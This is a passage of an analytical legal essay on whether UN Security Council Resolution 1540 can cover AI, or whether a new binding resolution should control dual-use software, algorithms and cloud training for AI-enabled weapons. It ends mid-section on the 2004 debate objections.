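# A New UN Security Council Resolution on AI: The Case for Controlling Dual-Use Software, Algorithms and Cloud Training

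## Resolution 1540 and the proposal for a second resolution on AI

On 28 April 2004 the United Nations Security Council adopted Resolution 1540, which obliges every state to keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and their delivery systems away from terrorists, smugglers and other non-state actors. The text does not mention artificial intelligence. Beatrice Nicolini, in *Reassessing Non-Proliferation in the Age of Autonomous Systems*, argues that this omission has become a gap in international law, and that the Council should close it by either rewriting Resolution 1540 or adopting a separate binding resolution on AI and emerging technologies.

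The separate resolution is the more ambitious idea. It would have every government track who has software, algorithms and rented computing power and keep them from the wrong people, roughly as governments already do with enriched uranium and nerve-agent ingredients. The gap itself is much clearer than whether the resolution could work, legally and technically, or whether the Council's members would ever vote for it.

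### How a Security Council resolution binds states

The Council has fifteen members, five of which (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) are permanent and hold a veto. A resolution passes with nine votes in favour and no veto, as the Stimson Center's *The Implementation of UN Security Council Resolution 1540* explains. A permanent member can abstain without blocking a resolution. On 7 December 2026, Russia and the United States both abstained on Resolution 2840, about medical care in war, and it passed with 13 votes, according to Xinhua's *UN Security Council adopts resolution on protection of medical care* (2026).

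The binding force comes from the UN Charter, the treaty that every member state accepted on joining. In Article 25, the members agree to "accept and carry out the decisions of the Security Council". Christer Ahlström's *United Nations Security Council Resolution 1540*, an analysis for the yearbook of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, therefore distinguishes the numbered paragraphs of a resolution by their verbs. In his reading, states have a legal duty to do what the Council "decides" they shall do, while anything it "calls upon" or "invites" them to do is a recommendation.

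To impose general duties, the Council relies on Chapter VII of the Charter, which covers threats to the peace. It first determines under Article 39 that a threat exists. It can then decide on measures short of armed force under Article 41, which lists examples such as cutting economic relations, though Ahlström notes that the list is open-ended. Resolution 1540 follows this order. Its first paragraph declares the spread of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons a threat to international peace and security, and the Council then invokes Chapter VII and sets out its decisions. Chatham House, the London policy institute, wrote in a 2004 briefing that naming the threat allowed the Council to lay down binding rules. Under Article 103, Charter duties prevail over those in any other treaty. A binding resolution on AI would have to go through the same steps.

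In the General Assembly, by contrast, every UN member has a vote, but on questions of this kind the Assembly can only recommend. In November 2026 one of its committees approved a draft on the governance of non-military AI by 79 votes to 57, with 47 abstentions, according to EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026). If the full Assembly adopted the draft, it would not legally bind any state, including those that voted for it.

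A treaty creates legal duties only for the states that join it, and states must first agree to negotiate one. That same month, about 100 countries pushed in Geneva for talks on a binding instrument on lethal autonomous weapons but failed to secure them, according to the 24 November edition of Global Issues' *Security Council LIVE* (2026). The Council can avoid both problems because a resolution backed by at least nine of its members, and vetoed by no permanent member, can bind all 193 UN members at once, including those that had no say in the text.

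### What Resolution 1540 requires

The Council wrote Resolution 1540 to fill a gap in the existing treaties on nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, which mainly govern how states act toward each other. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, and then the exposure of the Pakistani scientist A. Q. Khan's private network for selling nuclear technology, governments worried about non-state buyers and sellers. President George W. Bush called for a resolution in a speech in September 2003, and the United States negotiated a draft first with the other permanent members. More than a third of the UN's members wanted to speak at an open debate on 22 April 2004, according to Reaching Critical Will's *UN Security Council Resolution 1540*. Many supported the aim but disliked the procedure. The Council adopted the text unanimously on 28 April.

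The core of the UN Security Council's *Resolution 1540 (2004)* is its first three numbered paragraphs, each of which opens with "decides".

Paragraph 1 forbids states from giving any form of support to non-state actors that try to develop, acquire, make, possess, transport, transfer or use the weapons or their means of delivery. Ahlström takes "any form of support" to include money and technology as well as the weapons themselves.

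Paragraph 2 requires every state to adopt and enforce laws that prohibit non-state actors from doing any of these things. The laws must also cover attempts, accomplices and financiers.

Paragraph 3 is the longest and the most expensive to carry out. States must account for sensitive items and secure them in production, use, storage and transport; protect them physically; police their borders against trafficking and brokering; and run export controls. These controls must cover goods passing through a country, the financing and transport of shipments, and end users, with penalties for violations. Paragraph 3 sets a general duty to keep dangerous items under control, whereas the first two paragraphs single out non-state actors. Most of Nicolini's proposals for AI are modeled on this paragraph.

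Paragraph 4 set up a committee of all fifteen Council members, at first for two years, to report on how states were carrying out the resolution. Later resolutions have extended the committee's mandate and, in 2011, gave it a formal group of experts. The Council "calls upon" states to send the committee a first report within six months, which is weaker than the obligation Reaching Critical Will describes. The resolution provides no sanction for a state that ignores it. Ahlström reports that 62 of the 191 UN members had sent nothing by April 2006. Of the 129 that had reported, 80 had some export controls on the relevant items, and only 38 controlled intangible transfers, in which know-how or software passes to someone abroad without a physical shipment. Those figures are twenty years old, but they give an idea of how far behind many states started on the kind of control that matters most for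 AI.

Three definitions at the end of the resolution fix its reach:

- A non-state actor is a person or entity "not acting under the lawful authority of any State" in the activity concerned. Motive is irrelevant, so a profit-seeking supplier such as the Khan network falls under it as much as a terrorist group does.
- Means of delivery are missiles, rockets and other unmanned systems that can deliver nuclear, chemical or biological weapons and "that are specially designed for such use".
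- Related materials are materials, equipment and technology that someone could use to design, develop, produce or use the weapons or their means of delivery. They must also appear in a relevant multilateral treaty or arrangement, or on a national control list.

Ahlström criticizes the drafting of Resolution 1540. The words "specially designed" narrow the definition of delivery systems so much that few existing systems other than nuclear ones meet it. The definition of "related materials" is too broad, since the resolution never identifies which treaties, arrangements or national lists count. The resolution also requires "appropriate" and "effective" laws without giving a standard for either, so each state judges its own compliance. Whether AI could already fall under one of these definitions is disputed; Nicolini thinks it cannot.

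### Models, weights and rented computers

An AI model consists of a very long list of numbers, called weights, and a program that uses them. During training, a computer runs the model on examples (text, images, sensor readings) and adjusts the weights a little each time to bring the output closer to what the developer wants. The trained weights are stored in a file, and anyone who has a copy can run the model and change it, while the original owner still has theirs. A model with 70 billion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up 140 gigabytes, which fits on a portable drive.

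Making that file in the first place is hard, because training needs an enormous amount of arithmetic. The total is the training compute, which developers count in floating-point operations, or FLOP. For language models there is a common rule of thumb:

$$C \approx 6ND$$

Here $C$ is the training compute, $N$ is the number of weights, and $D$ is the number of tokens (word fragments) in the training data. Training a model with 70 billion weights on 15 trillion tokens therefore takes about $6.3 \times 10^{24}$ operations.

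Fine-tuning means training an existing model further, usually on a small, specialised dataset. By the same rule, fine-tuning the 70-billion-weight model on 100 million new tokens takes about $4.2 \times 10^{19}$ operations, some 150,000 times fewer than the original training. A control designed to detect very large training runs would therefore catch the original training but could easily miss the fine-tuning, even though fine-tuning may be what adapts a general model to a military task.

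Few organisations own enough specialised chips for large-scale training, so many rent them through cloud computing. The customer uploads data and runs the training on the provider's machines, which may be in another country. The provider can in principle see who is paying and how much computing they use. This makes the cloud an obvious place for a control, which is why the proposed resolution has a separate clause on cloud training.

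The remaining term, "dual-use", has an export-control meaning, which Ahlström gives as goods that were not specially designed, developed or adapted for military use but that a military programme could use. Nicolini applies the term to nearly all of AI, because commercial firms make the leading models and everyone uses the chips, cloud services and software libraries behind them. She also writes that Resolution 1540 traditionally uses the term for materials and equipment, but the term does not appear in the resolution, which refers to related materials and, separately, to cooperation for peaceful purposes. A second resolution regulating "dual-use software" therefore could not take a definition of the term from the first.

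### Nicolini's two options

Nicolini begins by arguing that customs officers, satellites and laboratory inspectors can find a physical object such as a centrifuge but are of little use against a downloaded file. Her main example is Libya in 2020, where, according to a UN panel of experts, a Turkish-made Kargu-2 drone may have selected and attacked targets without human intervention. She acknowledges that this account remains contested.

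She also treats AI as a separate danger from weapons of mass destruction. AI could help someone build or disperse a chemical or biological weapon, which would bring it close to the original concern of Resolution 1540, but she sets that possibility aside and focuses mostly on drones, targeting systems and cyber tools. Her proposal would therefore go beyond updating the resolution, because it would apply a method the Council devised for weapons of mass destruction to a much larger and more ordinary class of technology.

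Her first option is to update Resolution 1540. The Council would add AI, autonomous systems, machine-learning algorithms, AI-enabled weapons and "cyber-AI tools" to the definitions, extend the resolution to digital routes of proliferation, and require national laws on AI-enabled weapons. States would also have to report on private AI development relevant to national security, and the committee's mandate would expand accordingly. She cites three advantages: the existing global framework, the familiarity of the obligations, and the chance to avoid the politics of drafting a new resolution. However, she expects technologically advanced states to resist, and she sees a risk of stretching the resolution beyond its original purpose.

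The second option, the proposed resolution, has six elements. Her paper lists them in a single sentence, without thresholds or draft wording, so the comparisons with Resolution 1540 below help show what each would involve.

1. It would define AI-enabled weapons. Resolution 1540 never had to define its weapons, because treaties and long usage had largely settled what a nuclear, chemical or biological weapon is.
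2. It would regulate dual-use software and algorithms. The nearest counterpart is the export-control duty in paragraph 3, and elsewhere in the paper Nicolini mentions export controls for high-risk models.
3. It would require states to control access to cloud-based resources for training AI. Paragraph 3 already asks for controls on end users and on some services connected with exports, but a customer who rents computing time need not export anything.
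4. It would create mechanisms for international oversight of private AI development. Resolution 1540 only calls upon states to work with industry and inform it of its obligations. Nicolini wants transparency agreements, mandatory risk assessments and reporting.
5. It would establish norms for human oversight. This has no parallel in Resolution 1540, and it concerns how armed forces use weapons as much as who gets hold of them.
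6. It would set standards for data access and for model training with military implications. This is the vaguest of the six, since almost any capable vision or language model has some military implication.

The shorter version of the argument, which Nicolini (2026) published in *AI Weapons and Global Security* in March, keeps only the first four, which most resemble non-proliferation law. The fifth belongs with the long-running talks on autonomous weapons, and a Council text would be simpler to draft without it.

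Nicolini says the Council could tailor a new resolution to present threats without distorting the structure of Resolution 1540, but that it would need consensus in the Council and could take years to negotiate. This comparison is a little unfair to a new resolution, because amending Resolution 1540 would also take a Council resolution, with the same nine votes and five possible vetoes. Amending it would therefore avoid less of the politics than she suggests. Neither option strictly needs consensus, since unwilling members can abstain. The Council negotiated Resolution 1540 in seven months, though that resolution had the United States as sponsor and addressed a threat that no permanent member disputed.

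She leaves open whom the new duties would target. The 2004 definition of a non-state actor separated legitimate from illegitimate actors fairly well, because almost nobody makes nerve agents lawfully without some state's authority. But most AI developers are private companies that train models without asking any government for permission. If the Council copied the definition into a resolution on AI training, a literal reading could put an ordinary software firm in the same class as an armed group, unless states began to license AI training or the drafters found another dividing line.

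This remains an academic proposal. Nicolini, a professor of African history at the Università Cattolica del Sacro Cuore in Italy, offers no draft text, and the Council had no such draft before it in early December 2026. The university's repository holds the peer-reviewed final version of the full paper.

The Council has still been active on AI. In September its members were preparing a statement on terrorism after tense talks about its wording on new technology, according to the 11 September edition of Global Issues' *Security Council LIVE* (2026). Global Issues also reported that the Council's new informal group of technology experts first met on 18 November. The full Council discussed AI and drones on 24 November. But the Center on International Cooperation's *Aware but Unwired*, a New York University report from September 2026, concluded that the permanent members lack the consensus even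 for a dedicated committee or agenda item on AI, and recommended better use of the Council's existing tools.

A passage in Resolution 2840 is the closest the Council has come so far to a rule on AI. According to Xinhua's summary, the Council "demands" that warring parties respect medical care, but only "calls on" them to ensure that AI-enabled and autonomous systems do not undermine the protection of medical care. The Council also "affirms" the need for human judgment over lethal autonomous weapons, which comes close to Nicolini's fifth element. The summary mentions no controls on software, algorithms or cloud training.

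## Whether Resolution 1540 can be read or extended to cover AI

Nicolini's case for new law depends on her claim that no fair reading of Resolution 1540 covers AI. This is about half right. The resolution already applies to some AI that could help people make or deliver nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, although its reach varies from country to country. But it does not apply to the AI-guided drones and cyber tools that take up most of her paper.

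### Three readings of the text

Participants in this debate disagree about whether particular AI systems fall under "means of delivery" or "related materials", the two definitions that extend Resolution 1540 beyond the weapons themselves. No one in the debate thinks the resolution covers AI as such.

Punzi (2024), in *New technologies and AI*, thinks Resolution 1540 can be read to cover some AI. She argues that an autonomous system designed to deliver nuclear, chemical or biological weapons is a means of delivery, so every duty in the resolution applies to it. Dual-use AI seems to her to fall outside the resolution, because all the provisions concern things whose specific purpose is to spread such weapons. She therefore wants the Council to broaden the resolution to cover AI's effects on the development and spread of weapons of mass destruction, and to add guidelines for carrying out the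 new provisions.

Two details of this reading are wrong. A system need not be autonomous, since the definition refers to "unmanned systems", which include drones that a person flies by radio. And purpose matters only for means of delivery, which must be "specially designed". Related materials need only be things that "could be used" for the weapons, so even a fermenter in a vaccine plant can qualify. The preamble also warns against using peaceful goals as a cover for proliferation, which would make little sense if items with peaceful uses were exempt. Dual use alone therefore does not take a piece of AI outside the resolution.

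Nicolini argues that AI is not a delivery system because it neither carries nor disperses anything; it improves the systems that do. She also rejects counting AI as related materials, writing that the category has always meant things like chemical precursors, toxins and specialised equipment. She adds that states have never treated AI systems as falling within the resolution since its adoption in 2004.

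Nicolini and Punzi differ more in tone than in substance on means of delivery. Punzi is considering the whole weapon, while Nicolini is considering the software inside it. A guidance program on a laptop is not an unmanned system, but it becomes part of one when installed in a missile built to carry a nuclear warhead.

Hyuk Kim, a non-proliferation researcher, offers a third reading in *Artificial Intelligence*, an article on export controls. He accepts that AI alone is generally not a controlled item, but argues that it becomes one when it converges with items that states already control. The Nuclear Suppliers Group, in which exporting countries agree common rules for nuclear trade, defines controlled technology as information required for the development, production or use of anything on its lists. Kim gives the example of an engineer who specialises in anomaly detection, the automatic spotting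 of odd readings in data. Ordinary factories use these techniques, but if the engineer writes software that detects faults in equipment for producing a controlled material, passing it on becomes a technology transfer that an export authority has to consider.

Kim's reading is the most convincing of the three because it follows the way control lists work. A program's legal status depends on what it is for and what it is attached to, so there is no general answer to whether Resolution 1540 covers AI.

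### Technology on control lists

Resolution 1540 defines related materials as "materials, equipment and technology", and Nicolini's account of the term overlooks "technology", which includes knowledge. Her view that the resolution concerns only physical goods is also hard to reconcile with her own paper, which elsewhere lists technological expertise among the things the resolution is about.

The rest of the definition concerns an item's possible use and whether it is listed, and neither criterion requires a physical object. Some of the multilateral arrangements already cover much more than physical objects. The Missile Technology Control Regime is a voluntary agreement among states to restrict exports of missiles and drones that could carry weapons of mass destruction. According to SIPRI (2024), its controls also cover technical data such as blueprints, technical assistance such as training,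 and software. In 2003 its members added a catch-all clause, under which a state may control tangible or intangible transfers of unlisted items in certain circumstances. It is hard to think of an arrangement with a better claim to be "relevant" under Resolution 1540, so intangible items have been within the resolution since the Council adopted it. Ahlström's finding that 38 states had reported controls on intangible transfers by 2006 supports this reading.

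The objection to Nicolini has limits, though. First, the Council wrote only "technology", and export-control specialists usually treat software and technology as separate categories. A government that wanted to avoid the obligation could argue that the drafters left software out on purpose. The argument is weak, because it would mean the resolution covers the blueprint for a centrifuge but not the program that runs it. Still, a later resolution could rule it out in one sentence.

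Control lists are a larger problem. The missile regime covers technology tied directly to the goods on its list, and exempts basic scientific research and anything already in the public domain. A model whose weights anyone can download may well fall under that exemption. National lists could fill this gap, but no state has to put an AI model on its list. In paragraph 6 the Council only "recognizes the utility" of such lists and "calls upon" states to develop them when necessary.

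It is also unclear whose national control list counts. The more plausible reading is that each state must control the items on its own list, along with whatever the relevant treaties and arrangements cover. If any country's list counted for everyone, one government could expand the duties of the other 192 by amending its own regulations, which they are very unlikely to have meant to accept. But if each state follows its own list, the same model could be a related material in one country and not in another.

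Nicolini goes too far when she writes that the resolution cannot include AI without substantial amendment, because a government that wants to treat a dangerous model as a related material can already list it. She is right that nothing in the resolution compels a reluctant government to do the same. Because a model file can cross borders in seconds, effective control depends most on those governments.

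Her point about practice has held up less well, though it is still partly true. In September 2025 the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA) helped launch a project in London on emerging technologies and the implementation of Resolution 1540, according to its *1540 TechHorizon Launched*. Participants at the project's symposium in June 2026 discussed AI, autonomous systems, intangible transfers and capabilities that customers rent online, according to UNODA's *1540er Issue #4* (2026). At a forum on export controls in Manila in March, officials and companies from Japan and the Philippines discussed AI as a challenge for carrying out the resolution. UNICRI, the UN's crime and justice research institute, devoted an issue of its journal on Resolution 1540 to AI and related technologies.

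All of this evidence comes from workshops and journals. It shows that the people who work on Resolution 1540 see AI as relevant to existing duties, which is roughly Kim's position. Evidence that a government had told the Council's committee that the resolution obliges it to control an AI model would be much stronger, but none of these events produced that.

### What the Council added in 2016 and 2022

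The Council has returned to Resolution 1540 several times, and two of the later resolutions bear on technology. It adopted Resolution 2325 in December 2016, after reviewing how states were carrying out their duties, and Resolution 2663 in November 2022, to extend the committee's mandate. Punzi writes that later resolutions acknowledge the possible harmful effects of AI, but the paragraphs she cites are about rapid advances in science and technology in general, which could include AI.

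Resolution 2325 only makes recommendations about technology. The United Nations' *Security Council Adopts Resolution 2325 (2016)* (2016), a summary of the debate, records the Russian ambassador's explanation that the text appealed to states to take into account developments in science, technology and trade that non-state actors could use. The Council recognises that states need to control intangible transfers, but only in the preamble, which creates no duties. Brian Finlay, the head of the Stimson Center, listed illicit intangible transfers among the changes that had made proliferation easier since 2004.

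Resolution 2663 kept to this approach. India's representative welcomed its attention to new and emerging technologies, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Extends Mandate of Committee Monitoring Nuclear, Biological, Chemical Weapons* (2022). The Council adopted the resolution under Chapter VII, but that alone does not make each paragraph a binding decision.

The two resolutions help with interpreting Resolution 1540. After 2016, it is difficult to maintain that "technology" in Resolution 1540 means only the technology of 2004, because the Council has twice unanimously asked for attention to newer kinds. However, the two resolutions do not change the definitions or add a fourth class of weapon.

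### Three cases

Suppose first that an armed group builds a drone that sprays nerve agent and uses AI to navigate to a crowd. The drone is a "means of delivery" under Resolution 1540 because it is unmanned, can deliver a chemical weapon and was designed to do so. Every state must therefore have laws that forbid the group to make or possess it, and these laws must also apply to accomplices, such as a programmer who knowingly writes the navigation software. The AI makes no difference to this result, because a radio-controlled drone built to spray nerve agent would fall under the same rules.

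The case is harder if the group buys a crop-spraying drone and fills its tank with the agent, because no one specially designed that drone to deliver a chemical weapon. One can argue that rebuilding the nozzles and flight software amounts to special design, but the argument is weak if the group only changes the liquid. According to the United Nations summary of the 2016 debate, Venezuela's representative warned that drones could disperse chemical or biological agents, and the UN's disarmament chief suggested an open meeting on technologies that people could adapt as means of delivery. The practical gap is small, though, because the nerve agent is itself a chemical weapon, and the state must forbid the group to have it regardless of how the group plans to spray it.

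A biological design model is a better test of the resolution. Developers train such a model on protein or gene sequences, and it proposes new sequences with the properties a user asks for. Pharmaceutical researchers want these models to design drugs and vaccines, but someone else might want one to design a toxin. The model is not an unmanned system, so it cannot be a means of delivery. It could be a related material because it could help design a biological weapon, but only if a relevant arrangement or national list also covers it.

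If the model is on a state's list, that state must secure it, control its export and check who the end users are. If it is not, paragraph 3 requires none of this, unless one of the arrangements covers the model in some other way. Kim's idea of convergence may not help, because a list limited to information "required" to produce a pathogen would miss a model that only speeds up the work. Paragraph 2 applies in either case. It requires states to prohibit non-state actors from developing biological weapons by any means, so a group that used the model to develop them would be committing a crime. But if paragraph 3 does not cover the model, the company that published the weights for drug research would have no duty under the resolution to find out who was downloading them. This leaves a gap in an area the Council meant to cover in 2004.

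The first three paragraphs of Resolution 1540 do not apply to a finished AI-guided drone that carries an ordinary explosive. The drone may choose its own target and kill many people, but it does not deliver a nuclear, chemical or biological weapon and was not designed to. A component might still be controlled, because an autopilot on the missile regime's list could also steer a chemical weapon, and the definition of related materials does not depend on what a particular buyer intends.

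Nicolini is right that Resolution 1540 did not cover the incident in Libya in which a Kargu-2 drone may have attacked people, but this is because the drone carried a conventional explosive, not because it used AI. She also describes the drone's reported users as militias, and therefore as non-state actors. Elsewhere in the paper, however, she notes that Turkey was supporting the UN-recognised government in Tripoli. If the militias were fighting under that government's authority, they may not have been non-state actors under the resolution's 2004 definition.

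Resolution 1540 does not restrict cyber tools either. In 2016 the UN's deputy secretary-general, Jan Eliasson, warned of a hack on a nuclear power plant that would release radiation. The resolution obliges states to protect nuclear materials, and a careful state would include protection against hackers, but it does not oblige states to keep hacking software, with or without AI, from anyone. Punzi goes further and suggests that generative AI could itself become a weapon of mass destruction by manipulating whole societies. That comparison has no legal effect here, because the Council's binding paragraphs name only nuclear, chemical and biological weapons.

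Most of the gap is therefore conventional and cyber harm. The Council never meant Resolution 1540 to address these harms, so their omission is not a flaw in the resolution. There may be a good case for a rule that covers them, but it needs separate reasons.

### The strain of an extension

Nicolini admits that an update might stretch Resolution 1540 too far. How far it would stretch depends on what the Council added. A clause requiring states to control AI models that could help design biological weapons would hardly stretch it. Her own list of additions, which includes autonomous systems and cyber tools, would take the resolution beyond nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, the three classes that define its scope.

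The Council based its decisions on the threat that these classes of weapons pose to peace. The classes also tie the resolution to existing treaties. In paragraph 5, the Council decided that nothing in the resolution alters the rights and obligations of states under the treaties on nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, or the responsibilities of the international agencies that inspect nuclear and chemical sites. AI has no such treaty or agency. If drafters added "AI-enabled weapons" to paragraph 2, every state would have to ban non-state actors from making or possessing them before there was any agreement on which of these weapons are acceptable in the hands of states.

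The words "specially designed" would also be a problem. They keep ordinary aircraft and trucks out of the definition of delivery systems, even though both could carry a bomb. General-purpose AI is not specially designed for weapons delivery either, so if the Council kept the words, most of the AI that worries Nicolini would stay outside the definition. If it replaced them with a test of capability, navigation software in delivery drones and farm machinery could be covered. A middle course might be to test whether someone had trained or modified a system for weapons delivery, but that would depend on evidence about training that a customs officer is unlikely to have.

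Kim worries instead that AI could shift the focus of Resolution 1540 from non-state actors to states. He starts from the four things an export authority weighs in a licence application: the item's military potential, its destination, its stated use and its user. AI makes the first three less useful. The item is hard to define, as an American attempt to list image-analysis software showed. The destination matters less when a customer can receive software by email or use a cloud service abroad. The stated use is unreliable because of fine-tuning. In a study Kim cites, researchers used only infrared images to adapt a surveillance model trained on daylight images to work at night. A buyer could adapt civilian object-recognition software to recognise military targets in the same way.

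The remaining basis for control is the user, but governments disagree about which users are dangerous. Except for well-known terrorist groups, they judge users according to their own rivalries and alliances. When one government refuses a licence to a university or company in another country, that country's government may conclude that it was the real target. Kim recalls that during the 2004 debates some states already feared the Council could use coercive measures against them as well as against private groups. He asks for a common understanding of how to tell non-state actors from state actors.

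The 2004 text is less clear-cut on this point than Kim implies. Chatham House pointed out at the time that the domestic controls in paragraph 3 are not limited to private entities. Kim's concern is more about emphasis and trust than about legal scope, but it is serious on those grounds because Resolution 1540 depends on governments cooperating willingly. It does not favour a separate resolution, however, because the problem comes from the technology and would also arise under a new text that required states to check the users of software and cloud services.

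### Extending the resolution or writing a separate one

The usual argument for working through Resolution 1540 is that its duties already bind every state and that it has a committee to oversee them. *UNSCR 1540* (Zarka and Case Lackner, 2024) takes this view. It acknowledges the dangers of AI and weaponised drones, and proposes stronger and more universal implementation of the obligations states have already accepted. This is a good answer for the biological design model. A country with working export controls can add such a model to its control list. Without those controls, a country would gain little from a second resolution, because it could not carry that one out either.

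Extending Resolution 1540 to AI could build on the work of its existing committee, whereas a new committee would have to start from nothing. By March 2026, 157 states had named a national contact point for the resolution, according to UNODA, and the committee had published its first voluntary guide to export controls. The committee's mandate runs until November 2032. The comprehensive review due in 2027 would be a natural occasion to ask which states control intangible transfers and whether any of them list AI models.

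The committee is already struggling, however. According to Security Council Report (2026), an organisation that follows the Council's work, it had only six of its nine experts in March. In 2025 its members failed to agree on a programme of work, even after six revisions. They agreed on one for 2026 at the first attempt, but the British diplomat who handled the text told UNODA that it deliberately avoided areas that could have led to disagreement. Controls on AI would surely be one of those areas. Finlay warned in 2016 that nine experts could not keep pace with the demands of 193 states, and software audits would add to their work.

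Bringing AI in through the committee, by a new guide or an agreed interpretation, is also no easy way to avoid a Council vote. The committee adopted the 2026 programme by a no-objection procedure, under which a single member can block a document. An elected member that would have been outvoted in the Council could therefore block the attempt in the committee.

Amending the definitions in Resolution 1540 would require the same Council vote as a separate resolution, but it could also put the existing duties at risk. The 2022 renewal changed little of substance and still took difficult negotiations, according to Security Council Report's *Non-Proliferation* (2022). Britain and the United States complained afterwards that one member, which they did not name, had blocked a stronger text. In February of that year, Russia had insisted that the committee must not become a "controller or judge" and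 that its mandate should rest only on elements of earlier resolutions, as the UN Security Council's *Non-proliferation of weapons of mass destruction* (2022) records. China, explaining its vote for the renewal, asked the committee to keep to the core purpose of its mandate and to protect the right of developing countries to peaceful technology. Governments with these views could respond to a proposal to add AI by reopening duties that are now settled. If negotiations on a separate resolution collapsed, Resolution 1540 would remain unchanged.

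That is a better argument for a separate text than the tidiness of the 2004 definitions, but it applies only to subjects that do not belong in Resolution 1540. Punzi and Nicolini recommend remedies for different problems. Punzi is mostly concerned with AI that helps to make or deliver weapons of mass destruction. A short resolution would be enough for that if it confirmed that "technology" includes software and model weights, and obliged states to control those that could serve nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. Nicolini is concerned with conventional and cyber weapons, which no honest reading or modest amendment of Resolution 1540 would cover. A separate resolution could cover them, but the Security Council would have to make a separate finding of a threat to peace.

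## Whether AI misuse is a threat to peace on which the Security Council may legislate

To adopt a separate resolution on AI, the Council would have to declare some misuse of AI a threat to the peace and impose general duties on every state. It very probably has the power to do both, although governments and lawyers have argued since 2001 about whether it may impose general duties. The evidence is a bigger difficulty. Nicolini's main example, the drone in Libya, does little to support a new finding of a threat, and the Council's finding in Resolution 1540 already covers the gravest danger, AI help with biological weapons.

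### What counts as a threat to the peace

Article 39 of the Charter lets the Council act once it determines that a threat to the peace exists, but the Charter never defines the term. The General Assembly later defined aggression but not "threat to the peace", as Ahlström notes, so the Council has wide discretion.

In *The Security Council as World Legislature* (2005), the international lawyer Stefan Talmon defends a broad use of that discretion. He relies heavily on the 1995 Tadić case, in which a defendant before the UN war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia disputed the Council's power to create the tribunal. The appeal judges upheld that power and described a threat to the peace as largely a political concept. They also held that the Charter does not place the Council above the law.

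The Council's idea of a threat to peace has broadened considerably. In January 1992 the leaders of its member states declared that economic, social, humanitarian and ecological instability could endanger peace even without a war. They also called the spread of weapons of mass destruction a threat, and the Council repeated this in 1998 after India and Pakistan tested nuclear weapons. When the Council adopted Resolution 1540 in 2004, its finding that proliferation threatens peace was already twelve years old. The Council has made no comparable statement about AI, so the sponsors of a new resolution would have to argue from the beginning that AI misuse is a threat to peace.

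Some lawyers think that Article 39 covers only particular situations, such as an invasion or a civil war, and not general phenomena such as terrorism. Ahlström answers that this limit comes from the Council's past practice, not from the wording of the article. Talmon adds that the Charter gives the UN the task of preventing threats as well as removing them, which is hard to do if the Council must wait for a crisis. But he requires a reasonable link between the phenomenon and the use of force, and on that basis he expected that illicit arms trading, cross-border organised crime, widespread piracy, global epidemics and mass flows of refugees might one day qualify. Some misuse of AI would easily fit on that list, but AI in general would not, because most of its uses have nothing to do with force.

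After finding a threat, the Council can choose measures under Article 41. The one firm limit the Tadić judges saw in this article is that the measures must not involve armed force. Requiring states to pass a criminal law or run an export licensing office meets that condition.

No court routinely reviews the Council's decisions, although a court may have to consider indirectly whether one is lawful, as the tribunal did in Tadić. Ahlström suggests that the best sign of whether states accept a disputed resolution is how far they carry it out. Even a lawful resolution on cloud computing would achieve very little if the few countries that host most large data centres ignored it.

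### Why Resolutions 1373 and 1540 are called legislation

Most binding resolutions deal with one crisis. The Council orders an army to withdraw, for example, or cuts off trade with a government, and the measures end when the crisis does. In the 1990s it went further and set up war crimes tribunals, administered territories and drew a border. But according to Marschik (2005), in *The Security Council as World Legislator*, each of these measures still responded to a conflict in a particular place.

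This changed on 28 September 2001, when the Council adopted Resolution 1373 in response to the attacks on the United States. It obliged every state to criminalize terrorist acts, suppress their financing and freeze the assets of those who commit them. Colombia's delegate said the text did not name any country, society or group of people.

Talmon illustrates the difference with two orders to freeze funds. In Resolution 1390, from January 2002, the Council told states to freeze the funds of Osama bin Laden, al-Qaeda, the Taliban and those associated with them. Resolution 1373, from 2001, used nearly the same words but covered anyone who commits or attempts terrorist acts, so it can apply today to a group that did not exist then. Talmon considers a resolution legislative when its duties are general, apply to an unlimited number of cases and usually have no end date. Whether states have to pass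 laws to comply is not the test, since ordinary sanctions often require this too.

By his count, the Council had legislated four times by 2005. The four included Resolution 1540, the most recent, and Resolutions 1422 and 1487, which required the International Criminal Court to defer cases against certain UN peacekeepers for twelve months. The proposed resolution on AI would clearly belong in this group, because it would bind all states, name no offender and run indefinitely.

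Wang (2025), in *"Legislative Power" of the United Nations Security Council*, finds that the Council has largely avoided legislative resolutions over the past decade, having learned from the reaction to Resolution 1540. One exception is Resolution 2396 (2017), which obliged states to develop systems for collecting and analysing airline passenger data to find people who travel abroad to join terrorist groups. This is a useful precedent for AI because it concerns data and software. But the duty addressed a threat the Council had already recognised many times, and the Council has not repeatedly recognised AI misuse as a threat.

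### The case for the power

Talmon's simplest argument is that the Council may impose general duties because it can already impose the same duties case by case. If it may order all states to freeze the money of the people behind one attack, it may also order them to do so for any such attack. The argument works well for asset freezes but less well for AI, because the Council has no series of individual orders about algorithms or cloud customers from which to generalise.

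Speed is the more practical argument. The UN Security Council's *4950th meeting* (2004) records the open debate of 22 April 2004, in which Singapore's ambassador agreed that a multilateral treaty would be ideal but said that negotiating one could take years. Russia's representative said that the Council was both entitled and obliged to take legally binding measures on international security.

The Council's speed can matter even when existing law addresses a problem. When the Council adopted Resolution 1373, states had already concluded a convention against the financing of terrorism, but only four had joined it, and it was not yet in force. The Council took several provisions from the convention and made them binding on all states.

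This part of the argument looks strong for AI, since governments have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade without agreeing on a treaty. But the Council could bypass the delay over terrorist financing because states had already agreed on a text and were slow to ratify it. There is no agreed text on autonomous weapons, and if a permanent member is among the states that do not want one, moving the talks to the Council gives that state a veto.

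The UN lawyer Paul Szasz, whose 2002 article *The Security Council Starts Legislating* gave the debate its name, took an even broader view of the Council's powers than Talmon does. Talmon credits him with first suggesting that environmental damage could count as a threat to the peace. Szasz also thought the Council could impose general rules on states' own weapons, which Talmon denies. The proposed resolution would probably need the broader power Szasz described, because parts of it would affect what armies may build and use.

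### The objections of April 2004

Most speakers in the 2004 debate supported the aim of the draft, but many governments disliked the text and the way the Council was imposing it. The heading of the United Nations' *Speakers in Security Council Debate on Weapons of Mass Destruction Express Doubts* (2004) reflects these objections.

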